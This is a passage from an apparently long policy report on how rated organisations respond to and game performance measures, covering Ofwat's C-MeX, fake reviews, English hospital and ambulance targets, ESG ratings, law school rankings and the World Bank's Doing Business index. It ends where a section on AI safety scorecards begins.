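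A company could earn up to 12% instead of 6% if it was among the top three, had fewer complaints than average for its size, and scored above a set threshold. Ofwat derived the threshold from the top quarter of firms in the UK Customer Satisfaction Index (UKCSI), a survey that covers shops, banks and many other businesses. United Utilities, which serves north-west England, said in its response to Ofwat's later plans, *PR24 Draft Determination* (2024), that no company ever passed the threshold.

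### Falling scores, steady ranks

The average C-MeX score fell from 81.62 in 2020/21 to 75.74 in 2023/24 and to 73.99 in 2024/25, according to H2O Global News' *New Ofwat and BMG Research report reveals latest insights*. The ranking did not show most of this decline. Ofwat noted that Wessex, Northumbrian and Portsmouth kept the top three places in 2021/22 even though all three scores fell. Northumbrian Water led in 2024/25 with 80.36, a score that would have put it 13th in 2020/21 and earned it a penalty.

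Whether Ofwat should have kept rewarding half of the companies depends on why satisfaction fell. If service got worse everywhere, the rewards went to companies whose service had merely declined more slowly. If customers had become angrier with water companies in general, the fall was a shock common to all the companies, and Ofwat was right to exclude it by ranking them against each other.

There is some evidence for a common shock. Several participants in Ofwat's *Outcomes working group* (2023) thought that marketing, the level of charges and other outside factors were driving satisfaction among customers who had not contacted their company. Companies also cut one of the worst service failures, sewer flooding inside homes and businesses, by 43% in recent years, according to the Environment Agency's *Regulators publish first joint report on water industry performance*. But the same report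 counted 2,991 pollution incidents in 2025, so customers had real failures to be angry about.

### The 2023 debate

In 2023 Ofwat reviewed C-MeX ahead of its price controls for 2025 to 2030 and asked whether to keep it comparative. Ofwat's *Outcomes working group on C-MeX and D-MeX for PR24* (2023) sketched an absolute alternative in which all companies would have the same target and each company's payment would depend on its distance from that target.

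Supporters of the comparative scheme said it imitated a competitive market, where a firm loses income if it serves people worse than its rivals. Some companies added that three years of results were not enough to justify a change. Supporters of absolute targets argued that companies would share good ideas more freely under them, and would invest more readily if they knew how much they would earn for a better score. A group that scrutinises Affinity Water for its customers objected to penalising a company that had improved but still trailed the others. Scope, a disability charity, worried that a poor company could earn a reward because the rest were worse.

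Ofwat rejected absolute targets because it thought they would give weaker incentives, would be hard to set, and could reward every company for a general rise in trust in business. The fall in scores illustrates the same problem in reverse, since by 2024/25 only two of the 17 companies would have beaten a target fixed at the 2021/22 average of 79.6. Ofwat was less worried about cooperation and certainty, because companies could still share good practice and received draft scores for the whole industry every quarter.

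It made an exception for business customers in Wales, where it kept absolute targets because there are only two companies to compare. This agrees with the tournament model, in which the result of a comparison with a single rival depends heavily on that rival's luck.

Participants also suggested mixed schemes. SES Water wanted a zone around the median with no payments, because small differences in score might not reflect real differences in service. Ofwat replied that companies inside the zone would have no reason to improve. Thames Water wanted a reward for raising a score even if the company's rank stayed the same. In its response to the 2024 draft, it again asked that companies with poor scores be able to reduce their penalties by making clear progress.

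### A benchmark from other industries

Ofwat's preferred solution was to compare water companies with firms in the wider economy. A company would earn a reward only if it scored above the all-industry average, and scores from outside the water industry would also set the top and bottom of the scale. The lowest-scoring water company would then gain from every extra point, which it did not under the old formula.

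The UKCSI and C-MeX use different questions and samples, so Ofwat had to convert one scale into the other. Jones and Johnson (2023), in *C-MeX workshops*, set out the calculation:

threshold = C-MeX average + (all-industry UKCSI average − water UKCSI average) ÷ spread of water UKCSI scores × spread of C-MeX scores

Spread here means the standard deviation. In the 2021/22 figures, the all-industry average was 2.99 points, or 0.74 standard deviations, above the water average. Multiplying 0.74 by the C-MeX standard deviation of 4.31 gives 3.20, and adding the C-MeX average of 79.60 gives a threshold of 82.80. Six of the 17 companies scored above the threshold.

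Part of this threshold moves with the water companies' own scores, although it looks like a standard from outside the industry. If all 17 companies gained 5 points on C-MeX while the UKCSI stayed the same, the threshold would also rise by 5 points and the same six would pass. If they gained 5 points on both surveys and the all-industry average did not change, the threshold would be about 82.5 and 12 would pass. The industry could therefore raise its rewards as a group only if the outside survey also recorded the improvement, which is a useful check on gaming by companies that have learned to do well on C-MeX alone.

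It also means that companies would still affect one another's payments. In July 2023 Ofwat had said this would happen only if one of them was the best or worst performer in the whole economy. United Utilities objected that a company would control only one of the seven figures that decided its payment. When it applied the draft rules to past scores, it found payments moving in the wrong direction. Wessex Water's score fell from 86.1 to 84.8 between the first and second years, yet its reward would have risen from 0.07% to 0.35% of regulated equity, roughly the shareholders' stake in the business. Bristol Water's score rose from 80.7 to 81.0 between the third and fourth years, yet its penalty would have grown.

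United Utilities also complained about the level of the benchmark. On the 2023/24 scores, every company would have paid a penalty, and the industry's net loss would have risen from £10 million to £69 million. The company argued that comparing water companies with other industries was unfair because people who rate a department store have chosen to shop there. In the UKCSI for July 2023, non-food shops scored 80.8 and water companies 72.6, which fits the argument. But households can also choose their energy supplier, and energy suppliers scored only 67.9, so choice alone does not explain the differences.

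United Utilities had a financial interest in the old rules, under which it earned about £2.1 million in 2020/21. Its point about unpredictable payments is still strong, since a manager cannot easily justify spending money on service if a better score may lead to a larger penalty. It suggested using only industries similar to water for the benchmark, as several companies had in Ofwat's *C-MeX workshops for PR24* (2023). Ofwat answered doubts about the index by citing a correlation of 0.75 between the two surveys. The Institute of Customer Service, which runs the UKCSI, also planned to raise the number of people rating water companies from 1,687 to 4,000.

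The updated scheme took effect on 1 April 2025. The final benchmark may differ from the draft, because United Utilities' *Annual Performance Report 2025/26* (2026) still describes C-MeX as an industry ranking without the usual kind of target.

### Should complaints count?

The Consumer Council for Water (CCW), the official body that represents water customers, thought the argument about benchmarks missed the main fault. CCW (2023) wanted a quarter of the C-MeX score to depend on the number of complaints. It pointed out that Northumbrian, Severn Trent and United Utilities had earned rewards for 2021/22 despite having more complaints than average. A survey of people who have contacted their company measures how well it handled the call, but not whether they should have needed to call. Billing caused 61% of complaints, and no other Ofwat incentive covered it.

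Ofwat replied that a company could reduce complaints by making itself hard to reach. It also doubted the data, because an audit had found that companies applied the definition of a telephone complaint correctly only 84% of the time. CCW thought there was little risk of companies making themselves hard to reach, because it had agreed clearer rules with them on what separates a complaint from an ordinary contact.

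Both were partly right. Complaint counts cover a failing that the surveys can miss, but companies report them themselves, as Campbell's police departments did with crime figures, and staff can lower the count by logging complaints as enquiries. If Ofwat reintroduced complaint counts with financial incentives, it would need to audit them regularly.

Complaints also respond to events that affect many companies at once. In September 2026 CCW reported that complaints to water companies had risen by 56% in a year and complaints to CCW itself by 84%, mainly because of higher bills, according to LBC's *Complaints to watchdog about water firms hit highest increase in 20 years*. The regulator, Ofwat, had allowed the bill increases. A fixed limit on complaints would have penalised companies partly for those increases, while comparing companies with each other would have removed much of that effect.

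Ofwat planned to report on the updated scheme for the first time in autumn 2026, and the early figures come from the companies. Northumbrian Water says it ranked first for 2025/26 with a year-to-date score of 75.17, and United Utilities expected to come seventh. Northumbrian had also led the year before, with a score more than 5 points higher. Ofwat had planned to move most interviews to text message and email, so the drop in its score may partly reflect the new method. But CCW's *Water Matters 2026* (2026), a separate survey, also found a renewed decline in customers' views, after a record rise in bills in April 2025.

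### When the supplier can reach the respondent

Water companies have few ways to tamper with C-MeX. They supply customer lists, but the agency questions the customers, and a company does not know which callers the agency will pick. Companies' influence on the scores is mostly indirect. Some participants in the 2023 review feared that the survey of the general public rewarded publicity. Until 2025 companies could also challenge individual telephone interviews that they believed the agency had misclassified or scored wrongly. United Utilities estimated that successful challenges had added £80,000 to £90,000 a year to its rewards. Challenges can correct real errors, but a company has no reason to look for errors in its favour. Ofwat cited possible bias when it proposed to end the challenges.

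Car dealers have a lot of influence over their satisfaction scores, because the salesperson knows the buyer and often knows when the survey will arrive. Frederick Reichheld, a consultant at Bain & Company, interviewed dealers for one of the three big American car makers and described the results in *The One Number You Need to Grow* (2003). The dealers told him they went along with the satisfaction survey to stay in the manufacturer's favour and receive plenty of the best-selling models. Salespeople pleaded with buyers for top marks and offered free floor mats or oil changes in return. Some buyers offered a perfect rating in exchange for another $500 off the price.

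Reichheld proposed replacing such surveys with a single question about how likely the customer was to recommend the company, which became the Net Promoter Score. People gamed it too once companies tied pay to it. In *Net Promoter 3.0* (2021), Reichheld and two colleagues complained of employees who begged for a 10 or offered gifts for one, and of firms that never sent the survey to customers whose claims they had refused. These are consultants' observations, so they show that the tactics exist but not how common they are. They are also evidence against the idea that a better question would solve the problem, since the new question did nothing to keep the people being rated away from the customers rating them.

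Leaving unhappy customers out of a survey can raise a score as much as a large improvement in service. Suppose a supplier has 100 customers, of whom 80 would give it 9 out of 10 and 20 would give it 3. Its true average is 7.8. If it surveys only half of the unhappy customers, along with all the others, the average rises to 8.3. To gain as much by improving its service, it would have to get about nine of the 20 to give it a 9 instead. Buyers who see only the average cannot tell whether service improved or customers were left out, so they need to draw the sample themselves, or at least compare the number of people surveyed with the number served.

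Fixed targets and rankings both reward dealers for choosing which customers to survey, and in a ranking, a dealer that surveys everyone also falls behind those that don't.

### Why star ratings drift upward

Online platforms usually let any customer decide whether to leave a rating, so the seller doesn't choose the respondents. Many customers do not want to hurt the person they are rating.

In *Reputation Inflation* (2022), Apostolos Filippas, John Horton and Joseph Golden studied a large online labour market where employers rate freelancers from one to five stars. The average rating rose by about one star over roughly a decade. Better work could explain some of the rise, but the tone of employers' written comments improved less than their star ratings did, which suggests that employers were also giving more stars for the same work.

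One explanation for rising freelancer ratings is that employers avoid giving scores that would hurt the freelancer. Suppose an employer thinks a job deserves four stars. That rating helps the freelancer find more work when the average is 3.7 but does harm when the average is 4.8, because future employers compare freelancers with one another. At the higher average, the employer may feel guilty about giving four stars, or expect an angry message, and so give five. That raises the average and makes it even harder for the next employer to give four. The scale is meant to be absolute, but ratings rise because people read it comparatively.

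A change on the platform let the researchers test the explanation. The site had begun asking employers for a second rating that the freelancer would not see. These private ratings were harsher, and some employers who gave high public marks said privately that they would not hire the same person again. The site later began showing freelancers' combined private scores to future employers, without revealing who had given which rating, and the private ratings then began to rise too. Anonymity removes the risk of an angry reply, but employers still know that a low rating can make it harder for a freelancer to find work.

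Online ratings can cluster near the top of the scale. Georgios Zervas, Davide Proserpio and John Byers found in *A First Look at Online Reputation on Airbnb, Where Every Stay Is Above Average* (2015) that nearly 95% of properties on the home-rental site had an average of 4.5 or 5 stars. Hotels on the travel site TripAdvisor averaged about 3.8 stars. Airbnb hosts and guests often meet and can rate each other, while hotel guests rate a business, so it makes sense that guests are kinder on Airbnb. The homes may also have suited their guests better.

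Missing ratings also inflate scores, since disappointed customers may prefer to say nothing. *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (2015), by Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis, examined this on eBay, where more than half of the sellers had 100% positive feedback. The paper divided each seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's transactions, including those that drew no rating. A seller with 100 sales, 60 positive ratings and no negative ones then scores 60% instead of 100%. eBay tested the new measure by moving sellers who did well on it higher in the search results for a random group of buyers. Those buyers were more likely to return to the site, so the missing ratings evidently held useful information about sellers. Sellers did not know about the measure at the time. If eBay published it, they would have a reason to pester every buyer for a rating.

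Platforms can also word the scale so that the top answer is harder to give. In *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2021), Nikhil Garg and Ramesh Johari tested this on an online labour market. When the choices included a phrase such as "best freelancer I have hired", employers spread their answers much more widely than with stars. Employers had to compare the freelancer with others they had hired, and few people can honestly call everyone the best. The wording might lose its effect once freelancers' incomes depended on the answers, as happened with the private ratings.

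### Fake reviews

Sellers on an open platform can also write reviews themselves. Researchers rarely know which reviews are fake, so they have to look for patterns that honest reviews would not produce.

Dina Mayzlin, Yaniv Dover and Judith Chevalier compared hotel reviews on TripAdvisor and Expedia in *Promotional Reviews* (2014). Anyone could post a review on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked through the site. A fake review on Expedia therefore cost at least the price of a room. In the gaming model, this means a higher k, the cost of gaming relative to real work. If hotels were faking reviews, the reviews on the two sites should have differed most for the hotels with the most to gain.

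The researchers found that independent hotels with small owners had more five-star reviews on TripAdvisor, relative to Expedia, than chain hotels did. They estimated that an independent hotel with a small owner had about seven more positive reviews than a chain hotel with a large owner, where a typical hotel had around 120 reviews. A chain risks its whole brand if one of its hotels is caught faking reviews, while a small owner risks less and keeps all the profit. Hotels with a close neighbour also had more one-star and two-star reviews on TripAdvisor, especially if the neighbour was an independent with a small owner.

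The two sites attract different travellers, which could affect their ratings but would not easily explain why a hotel's bad reviews depended on who owned the building next door.

Michael Luca and Georgios Zervas studied Yelp reviews of Boston-area restaurants in *Fake It Till You Make It* (2016). They used the reviews that Yelp had filtered out as suspicious, about 16% of the total, as a stand-in for fakes. Restaurants were more likely to have suspicious five-star reviews when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones, and chains were less likely to have them. Suspicious bad reviews became more common when a restaurant faced more competition from independent restaurants serving similar food. Yelp's filter surely misses some fakes and removes some real reviews, so the 16% does not measure fraud. The patterns are more informative than the total, and they agree with the hotel study.

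Like sabotage in the tournament model, a fake bad review of a rival helps a business only if someone compares the two businesses, as customers do on a page of search results. In both studies, customers created the contest by choosing between neighbouring businesses, although the platform had not set up a contest with prizes.

Checking that a reviewer bought the product is a weaker defence against fake reviews when sellers can refund the price. In *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio followed about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers recruited reviewers through private Facebook groups. The reviewer ordered the product, posted five stars and got the money back, so Amazon had a record of a real purchase. Ratings and sales rank improved quickly, and a better rank makes a product easier to find. After the sellers stopped recruiting, ratings fell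 and one-star reviews became more common, which suggests that many of these products had disappointed ordinary buyers. Amazon deleted a large share of the reviews, but usually only after the sellers had benefited from them for months.

Convincing fake reviews also now cost almost nothing to write. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Weiyao Meng and colleagues (2025) asked people to tell real product reviews from ones written by AI. Participants were right 50.8% of the time, hardly better than chance, and language models did no better. Platforms therefore can't rely as much on the text of a review and need other evidence, such as payment records and links between accounts.

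In *Misinformation and Mistrust*, a study of Amazon, Ashvin Gandhi, Brett Hollenbeck and Zhijian Li (2025) separate two effects of fake reviews. Inflated ratings lead some shoppers to buy the wrong product, and general suspicion of reviews makes others give less weight to good ratings that sellers have earned. An honest seller can therefore lose sales to a cheat and also benefit less from its own good reviews.

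An American rule in force since October 2024 bans fake reviews and paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative. Since April 2025, British law has banned fake reviews and required sites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps against fake ones. These rules cover published reviews, so a buyer that privately surveys its suppliers' customers would have to use the contract to ban suppliers from pleading with customers or giving them gifts for good scores.

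## When organisations are ranked in public, how much of the change is real?

A rater can influence an organisation just by publishing its results. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) describes how Judith Hibbard, an American health policy researcher, and several colleagues tested this on hospitals in Wisconsin. They rated 24 hospitals on deaths and complications and publicised the results through newspapers, libraries and a website. Managers in a second group of hospitals saw their results privately, and a third group got no report. The publicly rated hospitals made significantly greater efforts to improve than the other two groups. Their managers did not expect to lose patients, and patients did not later move away from low-rated hospitals. The managers of the poorly rated hospitals acted because they were worried about their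 reputations.

Concern for reputation seems to motivate mainly the organisations ranked lowest. When New York State began publishing death rates after heart surgery, the hospitals it named as unusually bad used the figures to improve, while mediocre hospitals largely ignored them. Adam Oliver of the London School of Economics offers an explanation in *Research on financial and non-financial incentives* (2014), a report for the English health regulator Monitor. People tend to feel a loss about twice as strongly as a gain of the same size, so managers who fall below the standing they expect try hard to recover it. He adds that managers who always expect to do badly may stop caring.

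Managers who fear for their reputations can also protect them by changing the figures. Researchers have used several methods to find out how much of a reported improvement was real.

### Comparing with organisations that nobody rated

From 2001 to 2005 the government in England gave hospitals an annual rating of zero to three stars. Most of the "key targets" were for waiting times, and a hospital that failed a few key targets got no stars. The health secretary called the first 12 zero-star hospitals the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. The key targets were fixed, so the most important part of the scheme was a heavily publicised absolute rating, although researchers often call the star ratings a ranking.

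Wales had similar hospitals and similar increases in funding, but its government published no such ratings. Managers there believed that missing a target brought extra money. Besley, Bevan and Burchardi (2009), in *Naming and shaming*, used Wales as a comparison group:

effect of the English scheme = change in England − change in Wales

If the number of long waits at a typical hospital fell by 100 in England and by 30 in Wales, the estimated effect would be a fall of 70. Anything that shortened waits equally in both countries cancels out, much as a change that affects everyone equally does in a ranking.

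Under the English targets, the government limited waits for planned treatment to 18 months, then 15, then 12, then 9. At a hospital with a typical waiting list, the first three limits cut the number of patients waiting longer than the limit to zero. The nine-month limit cut the number waiting between 9 and 12 months by 67%.

Part of this gain came from making other patients wait longer. After the first two limits took effect, more people waited between three and nine months, because hospitals gave priority to those whose waits were about to exceed a limit. In the first two years this made the average wait up to a month longer than it would otherwise have been, but by the fourth year the effect had disappeared. There is a fair case for treating someone who has waited 17 months before someone who has waited four, so calling this gaming is a little harsh unless the person who has waited four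 months is more seriously ill.

Besley and colleagues found little evidence that hospitals had shortened waits by letting care get worse. Hospital death rates fell steadily in England but not in Wales, although this crude measure omits deaths outside hospital. Money alone does not explain the difference between the countries, because Welsh health spending rose at a similar rate. Oliver points out, however, that a huge rise in spending made shorter waits possible, and he doubts that the scheme would work as well on a tight budget.

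English managers faced both public shame and the threat of dismissal, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. Because England punished failure while the other country seemed to reward it, the comparison also probably overstates what publicity alone would achieve.

Schools provide a cleaner test of publicity. Wales stopped publishing school league tables in 2001, while England continued. Bevan and Wilson (2013), in *Does 'naming and shaming' work for schools and hospitals?*, report that results then became worse in Wales than in England. In the underlying study, Simon Burgess, Deborah Wilson and Jack Worth estimated the loss at about two exam grades per pupil, totalled across all subjects at age 16. The best quarter of schools showed no significant loss, which again suggests that publicity matters less to organisations with little to fear from it.

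According to the University of Bristol's *The success of 'naming and shaming'*, the difference was not driven by English schools gaming their results by steering pupils towards easier qualifications. The effect also did not depend on how much local competition a school faced. That fits the Wisconsin finding, because a school worried mainly about losing pupils should have reacted more strongly when it had rivals nearby.

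### Companies with poor environmental ratings

Companies can also react to a rating they never asked for. KLD Research & Analytics, an American firm, rated companies' environmental records for investors. In 2001 and 2003 it began to rate many more companies, without giving them a say, because they belonged to certain stock market indexes. *How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) compared these newly rated companies with others that KLD did not rate.

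KLD's environmental rating was absolute. KLD recorded whether a company had each of seven "strengths", such as recycling, and each of seven "concerns", such as hazardous waste. In their 2008 working paper on 653 companies, Chatterji and Toffel counted a rating as poor if it listed concerns but no strengths.

After receiving a poor rating, companies reduced their toxic emissions to about 53% of the level predicted by the trend among unrated companies. Emissions vary so much between companies that this is only a sixth of a standard deviation. Because the estimate uses logarithms, a few companies that cut their emissions to almost nothing could account for much of this reduction.

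Companies report their own emissions to the government, so Chatterji and Toffel also counted penalties for breaking federal environmental laws. The rate of penalties fell by about 43% relative to unrated companies. Adjusting emissions reports alone would not obviously reduce penalties, so the two results together are better evidence of real change than either alone.

Most of the improvement came from companies that had polluted more, relative to their revenue, than was typical for their industry. These companies probably had cheaper ways to improve. Among cleaner companies, those with poor ratings improved no more than those without a rating. Public ratings therefore seem to work best when they embarrass an organisation that can improve at a reasonable cost.

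One reason for doubt is that a company may get a poor rating after an unusually bad year and then return to normal without doing anything. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel (2007), in *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, found that KLD's concerns summarised past performance fairly well, so bad luck could have contributed to some poor ratings. The researchers checked that emissions had followed similar trends in all the groups before the ratings began, but they had only two earlier years to compare, too few to rule out a return to normal.

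Comparing rated companies with unrated ones would understate what the ratings achieved if the unrated companies also cleaned up. Sharkey and Bromley (2015) studied whether companies also react when KLD rates their peers, and Chicago Booth Review's *One way to tame polluters* (2015) reports that the ratings had such spillover effects.

Good ratings can have the opposite effect. KLD also recognised companies as generous if they gave more than 1.5% of their earnings to charity. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022), recognised companies then cut their giving by about a quarter, from just over 2% to about 1.5%. Companies that KLD rated but did not recognise as generous did not change their giving. The researchers suspect that managers of the recognised companies feared looking careless with shareholders' money and disliked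 the attention. These companies had also been safely above the cut point, and in the earlier model a supplier in that position has no reason to go further.

### A heap of results beside the target

A falsified figure often leaves a trace in the data, because the person who changes it wants to reach the target and has no reason to go beyond it. The best-known example is England's ambulance services, which had to reach 75% of calls that might be immediately life-threatening within eight minutes. From 2002 this was a key target in the star ratings, and a service that reached fewer than 65% in time got no stars. The table shows how many services met four standards in the year before star ratings (out of 32) and three years later (out of 31).

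| Standard | Role in the star ratings | 2000–01 | 2003–04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of life-threatening calls within 8 minutes | Key target | 3 | 22 |
| 95% of life-threatening calls within 14 minutes (urban) or 19 (rural) | Key target | 19 | 21 |
| 95% of other emergency calls within 14 or 19 minutes | One of many lesser measures | 13 | 11 |
| 75% of other emergency calls within 8 minutes | None | 1 | 1 |

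The large improvement was in the standard where most services risked losing all their stars. Bevan and Hamblin also report that, from 2003, England reached 75% of such calls in time on average, while the services in Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland reached fewer than 60%. Wales had the same target, but the government lowered it to 65% and then to 60% when the service missed it.

The Commission for Health Improvement, the health inspectorate, looked at the distribution of response times to find out how much of the English gain was false. Without interference, the number of calls should decline fairly smoothly with each extra second. In some services it rose to a spike at eight minutes and then dropped sharply. Inspectors used the calls recorded between seven and eight minutes to predict the number between eight and nine, then compared the prediction with the actual number.

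Suppose a service handles 10,000 calls and records a response within eight minutes for 7,600 of them, so it meets the target with 76%. The curve predicts 800 responses in the next minute, but the records show only 400. If staff recorded the missing 400 as within eight minutes when they were late, the true result is 72%, which misses the target.

Staff had "corrected" times in this way in about a third of services. The worst corrections raised performance by no more than 6%, while performance had improved by up to 20%, so Bevan and Hamblin conclude that most of the gain was not due to corrections.

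A heap can have causes other than gaming. At one service, the recorded times spiked at every whole minute because staff had rounded them by hand. A heap can also come from real effort, if a dispatcher sends the nearest crew to a call that is about to run late. The test also misses any gaming that leaves the curve smooth, such as starting the clock late or classifying only the easy calls as life-threatening. The share of emergency calls classified as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50% across services, according to *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006). Staff at many services alleged that colleagues reclassified calls to suit the target, but inspectors found hard evidence of this only once.

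Gaming continued after the inspectors exposed it. Auditors found that control room staff at the Wiltshire service altered the times of nearly 600 life-threatening calls between April 2005 and July 2006, up to three years after inspectors named the service as one of the worst offenders.

Even when response times are recorded honestly, they can be a poor guide to what the patient needs. The clock stopped when the first vehicle arrived, even if it was a motorbike and the patient had to go to hospital. *Flawed targets and the ambulance service*, in Public Finance, reports that as a result, one in four patients who needed hospital treatment had a further wait that the target did not count. Bevan and Hamblin wanted services to report how often crews restarted the hearts of patients in cardiac arrest. Someone would then have to explain why if response times improved but that figure did not.

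### Asking someone other than the rated party

A more direct check is to measure the same thing from another source. English emergency departments had to either admit patients or treat and discharge them within four hours. In 2004/05, hospitals' own records showed that 96% of patients were dealt with in time, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey said they had been. Bevan and Hood describe how hospitals improved the figure, for example by bringing in extra staff for the period when performance was measured or by keeping patients outside in ambulances until the department could meet the limit.

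Patients may misremember how long they waited, so the 19-point gap can't all be attributed to gaming. But their errors should be similar from year to year, which makes the trend more reliable than the level. Two years earlier, 69% of patients had reported waiting under four hours. By patients' accounts, waits did get shorter, but far more patients still waited over four hours than the hospitals' records showed.

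The American nursing home ratings described earlier show a similar contrast. The inspection stars depend on rank and use data from state inspectors, while the staffing and quality stars have fixed cut points and get most of their data from the homes. By early 2015, about 80% of homes had four or five stars for quality. CMS then raised the cut points, and the share fell to about half.

Outside records suggest that some of the self-reported figures were wrong. Prachi Sanghavi, Shengyuan Pan and Daryl Caudry (2020) used Medicare's hospital bills to identify about 150,000 falls that caused major injuries to nursing home residents. Homes had reported only 57.5% of them in the data that CMS used for its ratings. In 2018 CMS began measuring staffing from payroll records instead of homes' own reports for the two weeks before an inspection. Jordan Rau of Kaiser Health News found that seven in ten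 homes had lower staffing under the new method, by 12% on average. Homes may have caused some of that gap by calling in extra staff when they expected inspectors, in which case the old figures were accurate for those two weeks but misleading about the rest of the year.

The nursing home data do not support the conclusion that fixed cut points cause inflation and ranks prevent it, because the ratings being compared differ in both the kind of scale and the source of the data, and either difference could explain the contrast. A ranking might also have hidden the inflation without preventing it. If CMS had ranked homes by their reported falls, the number of top ratings would have stayed constant, but homes would have had the same reason to underreport falls.

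CMS has since added some quality measures based on hospital bills, such as how often residents return to hospital. These also have fixed cut points, so comparing their trends with those of the self-reported measures would be a fairer test of whether the data source is to blame.

### A test that nobody had prepared for

A rater can also measure the same quality in a way the organisations it rates did not expect. If they have really improved, they should do well on the new test too. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, has done this with crash tests. It rates cars as good, acceptable, marginal or poor against fixed criteria. In 2012 it introduced a test in which a quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles an hour, and many cars did badly. By 2016 manufacturers had redesigned 97 models, and nearly three-quarters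 then earned a good rating.

The institute then took seven small sport utility vehicles with good ratings on the driver's side and crashed them on the passenger's side. Only one would have earned a good rating there, while three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one poor. Some manufacturers had visibly strengthened only the side that the institute rated.

Drivers really were safer. The institute later estimated that drivers of cars rated good in the original test were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. It had also encouraged manufacturers to fix the driver's side first if that would help them improve more models quickly, since a car always has a driver but not always a passenger. Still, a buyer who assumed the good rating applied to both front seats would have been wrong about six of the seven models.

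Once the institute announced that it would also rate the passenger's side, manufacturers improved that side. Ten of the first 13 midsize cars it rated in 2017 earned a good rating. A surprise test can therefore check for gaming only once, because it then becomes another target. In this case the new target was useful because protecting passengers matters.

### Opening the books

Some gaming comes to light only when an investigator examines how the figures were produced. American law schools have competed for decades for places in the *U.S. News & World Report* ranking. Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed more than 200 administrators, students and others for *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), and found that schools had changed their admissions, spending and careers work to suit the ranking formula. For years the magazine counted only full-time students' test scores, so some schools moved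 applicants with weak scores into part-time courses. Schools also shifted scholarship money from students who needed it to students with high scores, and some hired their own unemployed graduates for short periods to count them as employed.

None of these tactics required a false figure, so an auditor would have found the numbers correct. Espeland and Sauder learned of them by interviewing people about what they did and why. The interviews cannot establish how much of a school's rise came from such tactics, but they help explain how a school can climb the table without teaching any better.

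Other schools did falsify their data. In 2011 an inquiry at the University of Illinois found that its law school had reported inflated test scores or grades for six classes of students, and the American Bar Association later fined the university $250,000. After Yale, Harvard and other law schools withdrew their cooperation in late 2022, the magazine said it would rely on data that schools are already required to publish. Schools still supply those data, but they can put their accreditation at risk by misreporting them.

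The rater can also be at fault. From the mid-2000s the World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked countries, eventually 190 of them, by how easy their rules made it to run a business. Governments advertised their rankings and passed reforms to improve them. In 2020 the Bank found irregularities in the data for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. Corrected data moved China from 78th to 85th in the 2018 edition. The irregularities had raised China's score by less than one point out of 100, but so many countries had similar scores that this moved it seven places.

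The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the Bank and reported in 2021 that senior leaders had pressured staff over China's position while the Bank was seeking more capital from its member countries. Kristalina Georgieva, who had been the Bank's chief executive at the time, rejected the findings about her. The Bank ended the ranking that September.

Even without manipulation, the *Doing Business* data may have been a poor measure of real conditions. Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett (2015) compared the Bank's estimates of how long it took to follow official rules, such as those for building permits, with the times companies reported in surveys. They found almost no relation between the two, since many companies in poor countries deal with officials case by case. A government could therefore shorten the official procedure and rise in the ranking while most companies noticed no change.

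The Bank's successor project, Business Ready (B-READY), published its first results in 2024, for 50 economies. It gives each economy separate scores out of 100 for its regulations, its public services and how efficiently the two work in practice. It publishes no overall ranking, but it shows which fifth of the economies each one falls into on each score. It surveys companies as well as experts, and publishes detailed data so that outsiders can check the calculations. Newspapers can still turn the scores into a table, but governments have no overall rank to lobby over.

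### England's new hospital league tables

England returned to public ranking in September 2025, when NHS England, which runs the health service there, published league tables of hospital, ambulance, and mental health and community organisations. The tables are due every three months. Each organisation gets an average score across measures such as waiting times, safety, patient experience and finances. The score determines its rank and, together with some overriding rules, places it in one of four groups. An organisation that runs a deficit cannot be in the top two groups, however good its care is. In the first table of acute hospitals, Moorfields Eye Hospital in London came top and the Queen Elizabeth Hospital in King's Lynn came bottom.

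Wes Streeting, the health secretary who introduced the tables, argued that patients and taxpayers have a right to know how their local services compare with others. The government also promised more freedom for the best organisations and closer support for the worst, and planned to link senior managers' pay to results. Hospitals reduced their longest waits when the star ratings made failure public, which lends some support to this approach.

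Researchers at the King's Fund and the Nuffield Trust, two independent health policy bodies, replied that a single rank is little use to patients. A hospital may be excellent at cancer treatment and slow in its emergency department, and patients can't judge either from a poor financial result. Specialist hospitals like Moorfields also have an advantage, because they treat a narrow range of conditions and many have no general emergency department. NHS Providers, which represents the organisations in the tables, wanted the measures to cover only what managers can influence. The hospital at King's Lynn, for example, has an ageing building held up by thousands of props, and its managers cannot replace the building without government money.

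The comparison with the earlier star ratings is also weaker because their most important targets were fixed, so every hospital could avoid the bottom grade by meeting them. The tables rank hospitals, so one is always last, and when scores are close, small changes can move a hospital down several places from one quarter to the next. Oliver warned in 2014 that years of naming and shaming under tight budgets could damage morale, and suggested that league tables should focus on rewards.

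After only a year, it is too early to tell whether the tables have improved care. They covered the whole of England from the start, so researchers have no unranked English hospitals for comparison, and Wales and Scotland have their own waiting-list policies. Ranks cannot show whether hospitals have improved as a group, and the underlying waiting times need checking too. In 2025 NHS England paid hospitals to go through their waiting lists and remove people who no longer needed treatment. Removing them is sensible, but it can shorten a hospital's list without anyone being treated, so researchers will have to count treatments and removals separately.

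## How do current safety scorecards rate AI developers?

Several organisations now publish safety scorecards, which grade AI developers' safety practices or their models' behaviour. The raters cannot fine a company or stop it from selling its products, so they rely mainly on publicity, as the Wisconsin hospital experiment did. Most of the scores are absolute, but journalists usually report them as a ranking. In one scorecard, a panel of experts judges whole companies. Others count what companies promise or disclose in documents, and a few test the models themselves.

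### Grades from a panel of experts

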